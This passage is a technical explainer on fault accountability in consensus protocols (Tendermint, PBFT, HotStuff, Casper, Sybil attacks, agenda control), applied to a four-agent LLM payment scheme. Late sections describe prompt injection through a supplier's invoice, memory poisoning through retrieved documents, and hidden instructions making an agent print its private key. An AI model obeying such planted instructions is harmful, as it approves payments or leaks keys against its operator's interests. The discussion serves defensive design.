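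The procedure for finding the culprits in Tendermint's *Lightclient Attackers Isolation* therefore first checks validity by comparing five entries in the conflicting record with those in the genuine one: the current members, the next members, the consensus settings, the state of the application and the results of the previous step. If any entry differs, the attack was lunatic, and the culprits are the genuine members who signed the conflicting record. If all five match, the same group was voting between two valid values, and the procedure compares the rounds of the two certificates. If the rounds are the same, everyone who signed both certificates has equivocated. If they differ, the procedure treats the case as amnesia and starts a separate investigation.

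### Why equivocation and amnesia suffice

To catch every attack, this procedure requires that a group with fixed membership cannot split in any other way. Widder reports in *Accountability and Incentives for Consensus*, a post on the Starknet network's forum, that formal verification has shown this for Tendermint: if between one third and two thirds of the agents are faulty, every violation of agreement involves a double vote or amnesia. In a group of 3f + 1 agents, that range is f + 1 to 2f faulty agents, or exactly two in a group of four.

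Suppose three of the four agents precommitted X in round r, and three precommitted Y in round r′, which is either the same as r or later. Any two groups of three agents share at least two members. If the rounds are the same, at least two agents precommitted both X and Y in one round, which is equivocation.

If r′ is later than r, the argument depends on there being at most two faulty agents. The certificate for Y must then include a correct agent, which precommitted Y only because it had seen three prevotes for Y in round r′. So a value other than X received three prevotes in at least one round after r. Let e be the earliest such round, and let Z be the value, which may or may not be Y. At least two agents precommitted X in round r and then prevoted for Z in round e. The lock rule allowed this only if Z had already received three prevotes in some round from r to e − 1.

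Z cannot have received them after round r, because e is the earliest round in which that happened. X received three prevotes in round r, since the certificate for X includes a correct agent that saw them. If Z also received three prevotes in that round, at least two agents prevoted for both, which is equivocation. If it did not, at least two agents broke their locks, which is amnesia.

Tendermint agents can misbehave in ways other than equivocating and ignoring their locks. Cosmos also lists double proposals and "spurious" votes, such as a precommit from an agent that has not seen the required prevotes. Both occur easily in an attack, and C made a double proposal in the first fork. However, neither can split the correct agents unless at least two agents also equivocate or ignore their locks. For this reason, Widder leaves double proposals out of the evidence that a system should collect.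 He also leaves out proposals made out of turn, because correct agents disregard them.

A proof written by hand can overlook a case, and Galois' *Formally Verifying the Tendermint Blockchain Protocol* notes that peer-reviewed papers have contained convincing proofs of protocols that later turned out to be flawed. Galois therefore modelled Tendermint in Ivy, a language whose tools check proofs mechanically. The model follows the published pseudocode almost line by line. It takes 350 lines, and the proof of accountability adds only 125. The proof holds for any number of agents and rounds. Tendermint's *Ivy Proofs* lists three results, each with its own assumption about quorums.

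| Result | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Classic safety | Every two quorums share a correct agent | No two correct agents disagree |
| Accountability | Every quorum contains a correct agent | If two correct agents disagree, there is evidence against at least f + 1 agents |
| No false accusations | None about quorums | Faulty agents cannot construct evidence against a correct agent |

The second result contains the completeness claim, because only equivocation and broken locks count as evidence in the model. If a third kind of misbehaviour could split the group by itself, the group could disagree without producing such evidence, and the proof would fail.

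The other analysis used TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems, and the model checker Apalache. It reached the same conclusion, but only for a fixed number of agents and rounds, as Galois points out. The published runs covered groups of four to six agents. The payment scheme has four, so the result is directly relevant to it within the number of rounds checked. It doesn't rule out a different attack on seven agents, or one that takes more rounds. Two teams using different tools reached the same answer, which makes a mistake in either model less likely, but the general claim depends on the Ivy proof.

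Both analyses also assume that membership is fixed, which is why the search for culprits has to exclude lunatic attacks first. They assume that nobody can forge a signature, so an agent whose private key has leaked counts as faulty even if its software is flawless. The proofs cover a model of the protocol rather than the software that runs it, so a programming error that made correct agents forget their locks after a restart would put the system outside the theorem. Cosmos adds that any procedure for detecting misbehaviour is specific to one algorithm, so a team that changes the voting rules has to check whether the list still covers every case.

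### Accountable safety

A protocol has accountable safety if a violation of agreement always leaves enough evidence to identify a stated number of culprits. *Short Paper* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2023) defines this property through an algorithm that examines the messages behind two conflicting decisions. Except with negligible probability, the algorithm must identify at least fₐ agents that violated the protocol, and it must never identify an honest one. It must not assume that any particular share of the agents is honest.

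Neu and colleagues show that no protocol can guarantee both that fₐ culprits can be identified after a split and that the system makes progress despite f faulty agents if 2f + fₐ is greater than n. The payment agents have n = 4 and f = 1, so fₐ can be at most two, which is also the smallest possible overlap between two quorums of three.

They also prove that a protocol that can always name f + 1 culprits must be safe against f faulty agents, even when the network delays messages unpredictably. Their argument uses four agents, A, B, C and D. Suppose D alone could split the group with the help of unlucky delays among the other three. The same messages could have come from a perfect network in which two of A, B and C were also dishonest and pretended to receive messages late. The record would look the same whichever of the three was honest. An algorithm that had to name two culprits would have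 to name at least one of A, B and C, and that agent could be the innocent one.

The converse does not hold, because some protocols are safe up to their limit but leave no usable evidence beyond it. The amount of evidence depends on what the agents sign and who keeps the messages.

### Why two votes prove equivocation but not amnesia

In the first fork, C signed precommits for both X and Y in the same round. A correct agent never does this, so the bank could verify the evidence without asking A or B.

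Two conflicting votes signed with C's key prove only that someone used the key twice. Widder reports that actual attacks are rare but that double votes do occur in production. Many operators keep copies of a validator's key on several machines so that one can take over from another, and a poorly configured backup may vote alongside the original. A company that runs two copies of C for reliability faces the same risk, because the copies may judge the invoice differently and both sign. The evidence looks the same whether or not anybody intended to cheat, and Widder suggests mild penalties that encourage operators to repair their systems.

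Amnesia is harder to prove, because the same pair of votes can be legitimate. Suppose C precommitted to X in round 0 and prevoted for Y in round 5. C was entitled to switch if X failed in round 0 and Y received three prevotes in round 3, but it broke its lock if Y never received three prevotes before round 5. The Ivy model's formula for unlawful prevotes requires a precommit for one value, a later prevote for another, and no quorum of prevotes for the second value in the rounds between, including the round of the precommit. C's two signatures prove the first two conditions, but proving the third requires knowing which votes the other agents cast.

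Investigators therefore have to collect the votes that all the correct agents saw and check each changed vote against them. An innocent agent can clear itself by producing the three prevotes that released it, if it can answer in time. If C doesn't reply, it may be guilty or its reply may be late. Cosmos makes a similar point about agents that withhold votes. It considers them unpunishable because they can always claim they never received the messages that would have obliged them to vote.

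This explains why two sources appear to contradict each other. Galois writes that after a split, Tendermint guarantees irrefutable evidence against at least a third of the participants. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi write that the protocol provides accountable safety only for equivocation and does not punish amnesia. Galois is referring to evidence in the combined messages of the correct agents, while Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi are referring to what the protocol can attribute from signed votes alone. According to Widder, CometBFT, the current implementation, records only duplicate votes as evidence of misbehaviour. An attacker who can cause a fork through either equivocation or amnesia therefore has good reason to choose amnesia.

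### How the design of a vote affects the evidence

PBFT, an older protocol that Tendermint is largely modelled on, makes it easier to prove that an agent broke its lock. When a new round begins, the agents send signed statements of their locks to the new proposer, which attaches a quorum of them to its proposal. In the second fork, C and D would have had to sign statements that hid their lock on X. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that one honest agent's copy of this proposal, together with the certificate for X, is enough to convict them. The culprits are the agents that signed the certificate and later reported a different lock.

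Buchman and colleagues removed these attachments because they become large when hundreds of agents take part. Tendermint needs no extra messages to recover from a failed round. But without the attachments, a cheating agent no longer has to commit itself to a lie in a document.

Sheng and colleagues found that even smaller details affect what investigators can prove after a split. They compared variants of PBFT and of HotStuff, the protocol by Yin and colleagues, in groups of 3f + 1 agents. All the variants are equally safe while at most f agents are faulty.

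| Variant | Information that links a later vote to its justification | Honest agents' records needed | Culprits provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | Signed locks attached to the proposal | 1 | f + 1 |
| PBFT with authentication codes | None that an outsider can check | Even all are not enough | 0 |
| HotStuff, round number in the vote | The round of the certificate on which the voter relied | 1 | f + 1 |
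| HotStuff, digest in the vote | A fingerprint of that certificate | f + 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, nothing added | None | All | 1 |

The authentication codes in the second row convince only the receiver, so nobody can show the bank who voted for what. The last three rows differ only in one field of the vote. If C signed for X in round 3 and its later vote for Y records that C relied on a certificate from round 1, the two votes show that C ignored a more recent commitment. If the vote contains only a digest, investigators must first find the proposal that matches it. If the vote contains neither, C can claim to have relied on a proposal that nobody else received.

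These figures apply when at most 2f agents are faulty. Sheng and colleagues prove that with more than 2f faulty agents, nobody can guarantee even one conviction in PBFT with signatures. They also prove that under a protocol designed for 2f + 1 agents on a network with known delays, nobody can convict more than one culprit, even with the records of every honest agent. A company that runs a smaller group because it trusts its network therefore gives up most of its ability to identify the culprits after a split.

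A similar repair seems possible for Tendermint, whose prevotes name only the question, the round and the value. Widder reports that he and his colleagues have developed a version that adds a second round number to each vote, which would make amnesia provable without adding steps or slowing the protocol. This version would produce evidence only after two conflicting certificates had appeared, so it wouldn't help operators find a misconfigured agent beforehand.

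### Signatures that hide the signers

All of this evidence depends on knowing who signed each certificate. HotStuff merges the agents' signatures into one threshold signature, which proves that three agents signed but not which three.

If the bank receives threshold signatures for both X and Y, it can still conclude from the quorum overlap that at least two agents cheated, but it cannot tell whether they were C and D or A and B. If A and C accused each other, the signatures would not support either accusation.

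Sheng and colleagues therefore replace threshold signatures with aggregate signatures, which also merge several signatures into one but include a list of the signers. The list needs only one bit per agent. In the order A, B, C, D, the certificate for X carries 1011 and the one for Y carries 0111. Both lists have a 1 in the last two places, so C and D signed both certificates. The list makes the certificate longer as the group grows, but four agents need only four bits, so a small group has little reason to leave it out.

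### Two rules that need only two votes

Casper, a protocol that Buterin and Griffith (2017), in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*, designed for the Ethereum blockchain, avoids the problem of collecting other agents' votes. Its participants vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals in the chain, numbered by height. Each vote names two of them, a source that the voter treats as already approved and a later target. Participants pay a deposit when they join, and they lose all of it if they break either of two rules, known as slashing conditions:

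- A participant must not sign two different votes with the same target height.
- A participant must not sign two votes such that one lies strictly within the span of the other. If the first vote runs from height s₁ to t₁ and the second from s₂ to t₂, the condition s₁ < s₂ < t₂ < t₁ is forbidden.

The first rule resembles the ban on equivocation, and the second serves the same purpose as a lock. A link between two checkpoints counts once participants with at least two thirds of the deposits have voted for it, and an approved checkpoint becomes final when such a link joins it to the next one. Suppose checkpoint 2 becomes final through a link from 2 to 3. A rival branch cannot have its own approved checkpoint at height 2 or 3 unless participants break the first rule, so it must skip both heights, for instance with a link from 1 to 4. The link from 2 to 3 lies within that span. At least two thirds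 of the deposits supported each link, so participants with at least one third voted for both and so broke the second rule.

In both cases, two signed votes from the same participant are enough to prove a violation. The participant cannot claim that an unseen message released it, because each vote includes its own starting point and the rules allow no exceptions. An earlier version of Casper had four conditions, some of which depended on whether the participants had already approved a checkpoint. Buterin and Griffith dropped those conditions so that nobody would need to know the state of the chain to judge a violation.

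## Classifications that cover every possible fault

Equivocation and amnesia account for every way to split a Tendermint group, but a company that chooses a different voting protocol has to work out a new list. Two theorems cover faults in a wide range of protocols. *The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) sorts all faults by what the correct agents can find out about them. *Validating Labelled State Transition and Message Production Systems* (Zamfir, Calancea and colleagues, 2022) shows that arbitrary behaviour has the same effect as equivocation on agents that check every message they receive. Stalled decisions need separate treatment because it is harder to prove who failed to vote than who voted twice.

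### An impossible sum

In an example by Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, agents F and H must each send D a number from 1 to 10, and D must add them and send the sum to K. (This D is unrelated to the payment agent.) K receives 23, although the largest permitted sum is 20. F had sent 12, which is forbidden, and H had sent 5, so D also added wrongly. K cannot determine this from the message, because six other explanations also fit it.

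| F sent | H sent | D reported | Faulty agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 23 | D and F (what happened) |
| 7 | 5 | 23 | D |
| 18 | 5 | 23 | F |
| 7 | 16 | 23 | H |
| 7 | 38 | 23 | D and H |
| 11 | 12 | 23 | F and H |
| 81 | 19 | 23 | D, F and H |

The seven rows list every possible combination of culprits. K's message rules out only the case in which D, F and H are all correct.

The classification generalises this kind of reasoning. An execution is a full history of every input each agent in the group received and every output it produced. K sees only its own part of the execution, but each message it receives rules out all executions in which nobody sent that message. Agents can learn more by pooling what they know, but a faulty agent can lie about what it saw, so they accept only evidence, which in practice means signed messages. A message signed by D proves that D sent it. If it includes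 an earlier message addressed to D, it also proves that D received the earlier message. An execution is plausible if it fits the evidence and every agent presumed correct follows its specification in it.

A fault instance consists of the specification that the agents should follow, a set W of correct agents (the witnesses) that pool their evidence, a set S of suspects, and an execution. W and S don't overlap, and at least one suspect is faulty. (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov write A for the specification and C for W, but here those letters name agents.) The size of S shows how precisely the witnesses can locate the fault. K can establish that {D, F, H} contains a culprit, but not that any smaller set does.

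### Three questions and four classes

Up to three questions determine the class of a fault instance.

1. Given everything the witnesses know, could all the agents in the group have been correct? If so, the fault is non-observable.
2. If not, could the witnesses and the suspects all have been correct, with the fault lying elsewhere? If so, the fault is ambiguous.
3. If not, would it be plausible that the witnesses and the suspects were all correct if one considered only the messages that did appear, and ignored the fact that others were missing? If so, it is an omission fault. Otherwise, it is a commission fault.

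Let φ⁺ be what the witnesses can prove from the messages they sent or received, and φ± the same knowledge plus the fact that they sent and received no others. Let π(φ, G) be the set of executions that fit the facts φ and in which every agent in the set G is correct. N is the set of all agents, and ∅ means no execution is left.

| Class | Condition | Example from the payment scheme |
|---|---|---|
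| Non-observable, F_NO | π(φ±, N) ≠ ∅ | D sees that the delivery note is missing and votes yes anyway |
| Ambiguous, F_AM | π(φ±, N) = ∅, but π(φ±, W ∪ S) ≠ ∅ | D should vote once C has passed on the invoice; no vote arrives, and D is the only suspect |
| Omission, F_OM | π(φ±, W ∪ S) = ∅, but π(φ⁺, W ∪ S) ≠ ∅ | A, a witness, sends D the invoice, and D never votes |
| Commission, F_CO | π(φ⁺, W ∪ S) = ∅ | C signs precommits for two suppliers in one round, and both reach witnesses |

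Each question has a yes or no answer, so every fault instance falls into exactly one of the four classes, whatever the protocol. The more substantial result is about which of these faults the correct agents can detect.

The same event can change class when the witnesses or the suspects change. The report of 23 is a commission fault if the suspects are D, F and H, because D's signed message is enough to show that one of them broke the rules. It is ambiguous if D is the only suspect, because D might have correctly added two numbers, one of which was too large. If F and H are correct and join the witnesses, as they could in the second row of the table, they can show that they sent 7 and 5. The fault then becomes a commission fault with D as the only suspect.

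Tendermint's two faults both belong to the commission class, although establishing amnesia requires more of the record. In the amnesia fork from the previous section, A had prevoted for X in round 0 and B had prevoted nil. Once A and B pool their votes, they therefore know that Y cannot have received the three prevotes needed to release C and D from their lock on X.

### What correct agents can detect

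Haeberlen and Kuznetsov define a detector as an extension of a protocol in which agents still run the original protocol but also exchange extra messages to help find faults. Each correct agent keeps issuing lists of the agents it currently suspects. A detector works for a class of faults if it is complete and accurate. Completeness requires that after any fault in the class, some correct agent eventually suspects a member of S and never withdraws the suspicion. Accuracy requires that no correct agent suspects another correct agent forever.

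No detector can be both complete and accurate for non-observable faults. Suppose that D votes yes in two executions. The delivery note is missing in the first, so D is lying, but it is there in the second, so D is telling the truth. A and B receive the same messages in both executions and therefore cannot tell them apart. To be complete, a detector would have to suspect D permanently in the first execution, but to be accurate, it must not do so in the second.

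The proof for ambiguous faults is similar. In one execution, D receives the invoice from C and ignores it. In the other, C never sends it. A and B again see the same messages in both, so they cannot permanently suspect D in one execution but not the other. C isn't a witness, so they cannot count on it to help, for example by resending the invoice through them. If they add C to the set of suspects, the fault becomes a detectable omission, although they still may not know whether C or D caused it.

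Detectors exist for omission and commission faults, and they can ensure that all correct agents eventually suspect the same culprits. However, a missing vote might still arrive, so the agents have no self-contained proof that another agent withheld it and must be ready to withdraw their suspicion. If message delays and processing times have known limits, the agents can establish an omission in finite time and suspect the culprit permanently.

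Omissions also take more messages to detect. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov count how many messages the correct agents must send, in the worst case, for each message of the original protocol. To catch a commission fault, at least one correct agent has to see both of the messages that don't fit together. Sending a copy of every message to the same f + 1 auditors, at least one of whom must be correct, ensures this with the fewest messages. Including the original delivery, that makes f + 2 messages.

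For omissions, an auditor must also make sure the message reaches its destination, so it receives a copy from the sender, forwards it to the recipient and gets a copy back. Three messages for each of f + 1 auditors, plus the original, make a total of 3f + 4. The payment group has f = 1, so detection takes three messages per original message for commission faults and seven for omissions.

The gap widens if at least half of the agents may be faulty and all correct agents must agree on whom to suspect. In a group of n = 10 agents with up to five faulty, commission faults still take seven messages, while omissions take 19 if the correct agents don't have to agree and (n − 1)² = 81 if they do. Any suspicion of an omission can be a false alarm, and without a reliable majority the agents have to send each correction to the whole group.

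### Assumptions that language-model agents strain

These results depend on four main assumptions: each agent has a deterministic specification, evidence consists only of messages, the network eventually delivers every message, and correct agents never let anyone else sign for them. Agents built on language models meet some of these better than others.

Determinism is the hardest requirement to satisfy. The specification must assign exactly one new state and one set of outputs to every combination of an old state and new inputs. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it might vote yes on an invoice one day and no on the same invoice the next. A designer could restore determinism by treating the random draw as a private input. But the other agents cannot see the draw, and for either vote there may be a draw that justifies it. They could not tell a vote that came from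 tampering from an ordinary one, so the fault would fall into the non-observable class.

The specification could instead cover only the voting rules, for instance that an agent casts one vote per round and waits for the invoice before voting. The four classes then apply easily, but they no longer cover the verdict, because any verdict satisfies the specification. A third option is to record the model version, the full prompt and the random seed so that auditors can rerun the judgment. This works only if the model provider can reproduce the output exactly.

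The restriction to messages matters because payment agents do much of their work outside the conversation, such as searching archives, calling tools and writing to shared files. In the model by Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, these are local inputs and outputs that other agents cannot observe, which is why D could lie undetected about the delivery note. A designer can reduce this problem by making the archive a group member that signs its replies. If the archive has sent D a reply that the note is missing and D then votes yes, the archive's record and D's vote together prove a commission fault.

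The assumption about keys is difficult to guarantee. Hidden instructions in an invoice might cause an agent to print its private key, if the model can read the key. That agent counts as faulty from then on, even if all its own votes are sound. A separate signing program that never shows the key to the model prevents this leak, although the model may still send it the wrong thing to sign.

Reliable delivery is the least problematic of the four, since software can resend a message until it receives a receipt. A message counts as delivered once it reaches C's software, even if it falls outside the text that C's model can process, so ignoring it is a fault in C rather than in the network.

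### Arbitrary behaviour reduced to equivocation

Like Zamfir and colleagues, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov let a faulty agent do anything except send messages in another agent's name. Both groups ask how much harm such an agent can do to a recipient that checks its messages carefully.

They use "equivocation" in a wider sense than the Tendermint analyses. An agent equivocates if it behaves as though it were running several copies of itself, whether or not it casts two votes in one round. For example, suppose every message includes the sender's complete history. D sends B a message with an empty history, then sends A a message whose history includes a vote from A but not D's earlier message to B. Even if both messages support the same payment, D cannot have sent both in a single run of the protocol, so anyone who holds both has evidence of equivocation.

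A message is valid if some run of the protocol could have produced it, and a validator is an agent that can rule out invalid messages by itself. The theorem compares two groups in which the same agents misbehave. In one group they are Byzantine, and in the other they only equivocate. If all the remaining agents are validators, they can experience exactly the same histories in both groups. A second version limits the total weight of the misbehaving agents instead of fixing who they are. If every agent has a weight of one, this limits their number. The researchers formalised the results in the proof assistant Coq, which checked the proofs by machine.

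In the proof, a validator discards every message that no run could have produced, so any message it accepts from a Byzantine D is one that D could have sent in some run. The accepted messages may come from runs that contradict each other, but a D running several copies of itself could have sent those too.

For this to work, the agents must also be "full nodes", which accept a message only after they have seen every message it depends on. Suppose A can send either "pay" or "reject", and D has to acknowledge whatever A sends. If A sends "pay" and D merely runs extra copies of itself, all of them receive "pay", and none can acknowledge a rejection. A Byzantine D could still send B an acknowledgement of "reject". That message is valid by itself, because D would have sent it in a run where A rejected the payment. But B, as a full node, refuses it because it has never seen a rejection from A. Zamfir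 and colleagues believe that they could drop this assumption if even Byzantine agents were unable to invent the messages that their own messages depend on, but they have not proved it.

A validator must decide whether a message is valid, which no program can do in general, because a protocol could have an agent send a certain message only if some arbitrary computation finishes. The examples by Zamfir and colleagues avoid this problem by including the full history in every message, so that the recipient can replay it step by step. With language-model agents, the recipient would have to either rerun the sender's model or check only whether the sender followed the voting rules, in which case almost any verdict would count as valid.

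A consistent lie therefore passes. If D knows that the delivery note is missing but sends everybody the same yes, it has sent a vote that a correct D could have sent, and it has not even equivocated. The theorem doesn't exclude this case, but it doesn't help a company prevent it either. It does simplify the analysis of a protocol. If the designers have shown that the protocol remains safe when some agents equivocate in this wide sense and the others are validators and full nodes, they need not consider any stranger behaviour by the equivocating agents.

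Zamfir and colleagues cannot draw the same conclusion about liveness. In this model, a message may arrive at any time, more than once or never. B may therefore never receive anything, even if every agent is correct, and no protocol could guarantee a decision under those conditions. A silent agent causes no problem that the network could not already cause. They leave faults of timing and delivery to later work, and suggest that designers might set separate limits for these and for equivocation.

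The thresholds for mixed faults in the section on fault classes follow the same pattern. Deceitful agents endanger agreement as much as Byzantine ones do, but they are not counted in the threshold for reaching a decision. Equivocation can therefore stand in for Byzantine behaviour only when analysing agreement, not when analysing whether the group will ever decide.

### When a stall has provable culprits

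A payment that never goes through leaves no conflicting signatures, and an agent that withheld its vote can blame the network. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) examines when the other agents can refute this excuse. The goal is a protocol that withstands the usual number of faults, just under a third of the group, and also produces certificates of guilt if more faulty agents than that cause a stall. A certificate of guilt is a message that can never appear against an honest agent if the model's assumptions hold.

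Because a late decision might still arrive, they first replace ordinary liveness with a deadline. They also need to limit how often the network can serve as an excuse. Under partial synchrony it may be unreliable for any finite length of time, so their model adds a fraction x. In any sufficiently long interval, the network may exceed its normal delay limit for at most this fraction of the time. At x = 0 the network is always reliable, and x = 1 gives ordinary partial synchrony. For protocols that withstand the usual number of faults, a stall can be attributed to culprits if and only if

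x < 1/2 and f < n/2.

The limit on f exists because an accusation of silence rests only on the accusers' word. If C and D refuse to vote, A and B can sign statements against them, but C and D can sign the same kind of statement against A and B. When half or more of the agents are faulty, they can produce at least as many accusers as the honest agents can, so any rule that lets the honest agents convict them also lets them convict honest agents.

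The limit on x has a similar explanation. Suppose votes from one part of a group are missing every morning and votes from another part every afternoon. The first part may be honest and have network problems in the morning, while the second refuses to vote in the afternoon. The records would look the same if the roles were reversed. The two cases can be told apart only if the network is reliable more than half the time.

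Under these limits, a permanent stall among the four payment agents cannot have provable culprits, because one faulty agent cannot cause it and two already make up half the group. Group sizes are usually one more than a multiple of three, and the smallest such group in which a stall can have provable culprits has seven agents. It needs five votes for a decision, so three silent agents, still less than half the group, can stall it.

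Lewis-Pye and colleagues modify Tendermint to prove that attribution is possible within the limits. Their version waits longer between steps and adds a third vote to each round, which agents use to report whether all pending transactions have gone through. Agents also share their records of which messages arrived and when. If a round makes no progress, these records show which agents failed to send a vote they should have sent if the network was working.

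When the network is reliable, honest agents never blame each other, so a majority never blames an honest agent. If the round also has an honest proposer and still fails, every honest agent blames the same set of faulty agents, which contains at least a third of the group. A faulty proposer could stall a round without exposing anyone else, so the protocol picks proposers at random and evaluates rounds in blocks, each of which is very likely to include an honest proposer.

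An agent that a majority blames in more than half of the blocks must be faulty, because the network was reliable in more than half of them. In larger groups, however, faulty agents can avoid being blamed that often by taking turns to stay silent. The full procedure first selects the blocks in which a majority blamed at least a third of the group and in which the blamed agents overlap enough with those blamed in many other blocks. This selects every block with a reliable network and an honest proposer. It also selects some blocks with an unreliable network, but these contain enough blame against faulty agents for the majority rule to work on the selected blocks.

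The number of culprits it identifies depends on how reliable the network is. For a group of 100 agents with up to 40 faulty ones, the formula gives a minimum of 34 culprits if the network is always reliable, 29 if it fails a quarter of the time and 25 if it fails 40 per cent of the time. No protocol can guarantee more than 34, because 34 silent agents are enough to cause the stall and the other six faulty agents can behave correctly.

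The company would have to wait for a verdict. Lewis-Pye and colleagues consider the model plausible for the internet if normal delays are limited to seconds and the interval over which the fraction x applies lasts tens of hours. With an interval of one day, a certificate would follow two days after a payment had gone unconfirmed for a full day. For language-model agents, the limit on normal delays would also have to include the model's response time, or honest agents with slow models would miss their deadlines and be blamed.

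These certificates are also weaker evidence than a pair of conflicting signatures. Two precommits signed by C in one round prove that C is faulty, regardless of what the network did or how many other agents were faulty. A certificate for stalling is valid only if the assumptions about x and f were true, and a faulty majority can issue one against an honest agent. By contrast, suitably designed protocols can provide accountable safety even if all but two agents are faulty.

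The result is consistent with that of Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, who show that correct agents can detect omissions without any limit on delays and without an honest majority. With their detector, each correct agent forms suspicions for its own use and may later withdraw them. A certificate of guilt, by contrast, must be final and must convince an outsider such as the bank. An agent can therefore stop waiting for D long before anyone could justify penalising D.

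When Ethereum stalls, its "inactivity leak" automatically and gradually reduces the deposits of participants that don't vote, until those still active hold a large enough share to finalise decisions again. The leak doesn't require proof of guilt, and it treats a participant that refuses to vote the same as an honest one that has lost its connection. Lewis-Pye and colleagues describe it as a heuristic without a formal specification or clear guarantees.

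## Faults in who votes, what is proposed and which votes are counted

A joint decision can go wrong even if every vote is well formed, correctly signed and consistent with the signer's other votes. One party may control several votes. The proposer may arrange the options to suit itself, or leave another agent's vote out of the record. An agent may vote for something other than what it prefers. The fault model from the earlier sections allows for all of these faults, since a Byzantine agent may commit any of them, but the model's guarantees differ from case to case.

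### One party behind several votes

Quorum arithmetic counts keys on the assumption that each belongs to a separate party. Suppose an employee enrols C and D as payment agents under different names. Each agent has its own key pair, so its signatures verify. If A, C and D sign a payment, the bank counts three approvals from only two parties. The employee can also have C and D sign one payment with A and a conflicting one with B.

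Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named this attack. It distinguishes entities, the actual parties, from identities, which are all that other parties can see of them over a network. An identity can be as simple as a digest of a public key. Cryptography stops others from forging an identity, but it does not stop one entity from creating many.

Without a trusted authority, two identities can directly prove that they belong to different entities only by doing something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles at once. Douceur shows that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest permitted member can still pass as ten members. He also shows that an attacker can create unlimited identities if a member tests newcomers one after another, because the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test.

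Vouching for newcomers has similar weaknesses. Once attackers can supply the required vouchers themselves, they can admit as many false identities as they like. Even one attacker with minimal resources can gain several identities if members test newcomers at different times. For example, if there are 100 correct members and a newcomer needs ten vouchers, the attacker can present a different identity to each of ten groups of ten members and get all ten admitted.

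Software agents make the attack cheaper. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a protocol for knowledge bases maintained by several agents, puts the marginal cost of creating an agent identity near zero. The protocol limits the influence of each false identity by giving newcomers a minimum voting weight until they have earned a reputation. But an attacker can create thousands of identities, and according to the paper, together they can outweigh established members. Attackers can also manipulate reputation. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent uses three false identities to report good experiences with a fourth.

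Tendermint networks instead tie voting power to a deposit, so a party gains no extra votes by dividing its deposit among many identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely, and that it depends on an authority that gives each entity exactly one identity. For a company with four payment agents, it is simpler to act as that authority itself and keep a closed list of members. The company would therefore have to check who controls each agent as well as whether the keys differ.

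A Byzantine fault model covers Sybil attacks if f counts identities rather than parties. If one party can hold up to g identities, the group needs f = g, and so n > 3g, to withstand that party. For g = 2, the group needs seven agents and five votes per payment, compared with four agents and three votes for g = 1. More generally, Douceur shows that a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty entities. If g has no limit, enlarging the group doesn't help, because each false identity adds one to n but three to 3f.

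### Keys under someone else's control

An intruder can gain two votes without any false enrolment, either by copying C's key while also running D or by breaking into a key store that C and D share. Both agents then count as faulty, even if their software works correctly.

An attacker can use a key without obtaining it. Suppose supplier Y hides an instruction in its invoice telling any AI system that reads it to approve the payment. C's model follows the instruction, and C's software signs the resulting vote as usual. The signature correctly shows that C's key signed the approval, but the supplier chose how C voted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats compromising other agents to act through them as another form of Sybil attack.

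The instruction does not have to be in the invoice itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes how a document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, without a detectable anomaly in either session. An auditor who examines only invoice 88 and C's vote on it might therefore find nothing suspicious.

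Each captured agent counts as faulty for as long as the attacker can influence its votes. The payment scheme can withstand one faulty agent. But all four agents read the same invoice, so a hidden instruction that captures C may also capture the others. If it captures three, they can complete a certificate without any correct agent.

### The order of the votes

Suppose the company disputes invoice 88, and the agents can pay it in full, pay half or reject it. They compare two options first, and the winner then faces the third. D, the proposer, chooses the order. The other three agents rank the options as follows.

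| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full | Half | Reject |
| B | Half | Reject | Full |
| C | Reject | Full | Half |

A and C prefer full payment to half, A and B prefer half payment to rejection, and B and C prefer rejection to full payment. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each agent's own ranking is consistent.

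A decision needs three votes, so D adds its own to the majority each time.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half or reject | Half (A, B, D) | Half or full | Full (A, C, D) |
| Full or reject | Reject (B, C, D) | Reject or half | Half (A, B, D) |
| Full or half | Full (A, C, D) | Full or reject | Reject (B, C, D) |

The option that D holds back until the second vote always wins, so D can choose any of the three results. If D has the same ranking as A, D gets its first choice by using the order in the first row, and everyone, including D, votes sincerely.

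The example assumes that D announces the order in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) compares such a fixed agenda with real-time control, in which the proposer chooses each proposal after seeing the previous result. Real-time control lets D adapt to the votes, but D can no longer commit to later proposals, which could in principle weaken its position.

A proposer can influence the result of some procedures even without a cycle. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) examines the successive procedure, in which voters consider one option at a time and accept it if a majority prefers it to everything still to come. Suppose A's first choice is full payment, B's is rejection and C's is half payment, while A and B both rank half payment second. Half payment would then beat either alternative by two votes to one. But if it comes first on the agenda, only C accepts it,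 and the group chooses between the other two options. An option that would beat every other in a two-way vote is sure to win only if it comes last or second to last. Given the voters' rankings, a computer can efficiently find an agenda that makes a particular option win, if one exists.

A chair may also want to make an option lose. *Dealing with incomplete agents' preferences and an uncertain agenda* (2009) examines both aims when some preferences are unknown. An option is completely safe from the chair only if it wins under every agenda, whatever the unknown preferences turn out to be. No option for the disputed invoice is completely safe, because each one loses to another.

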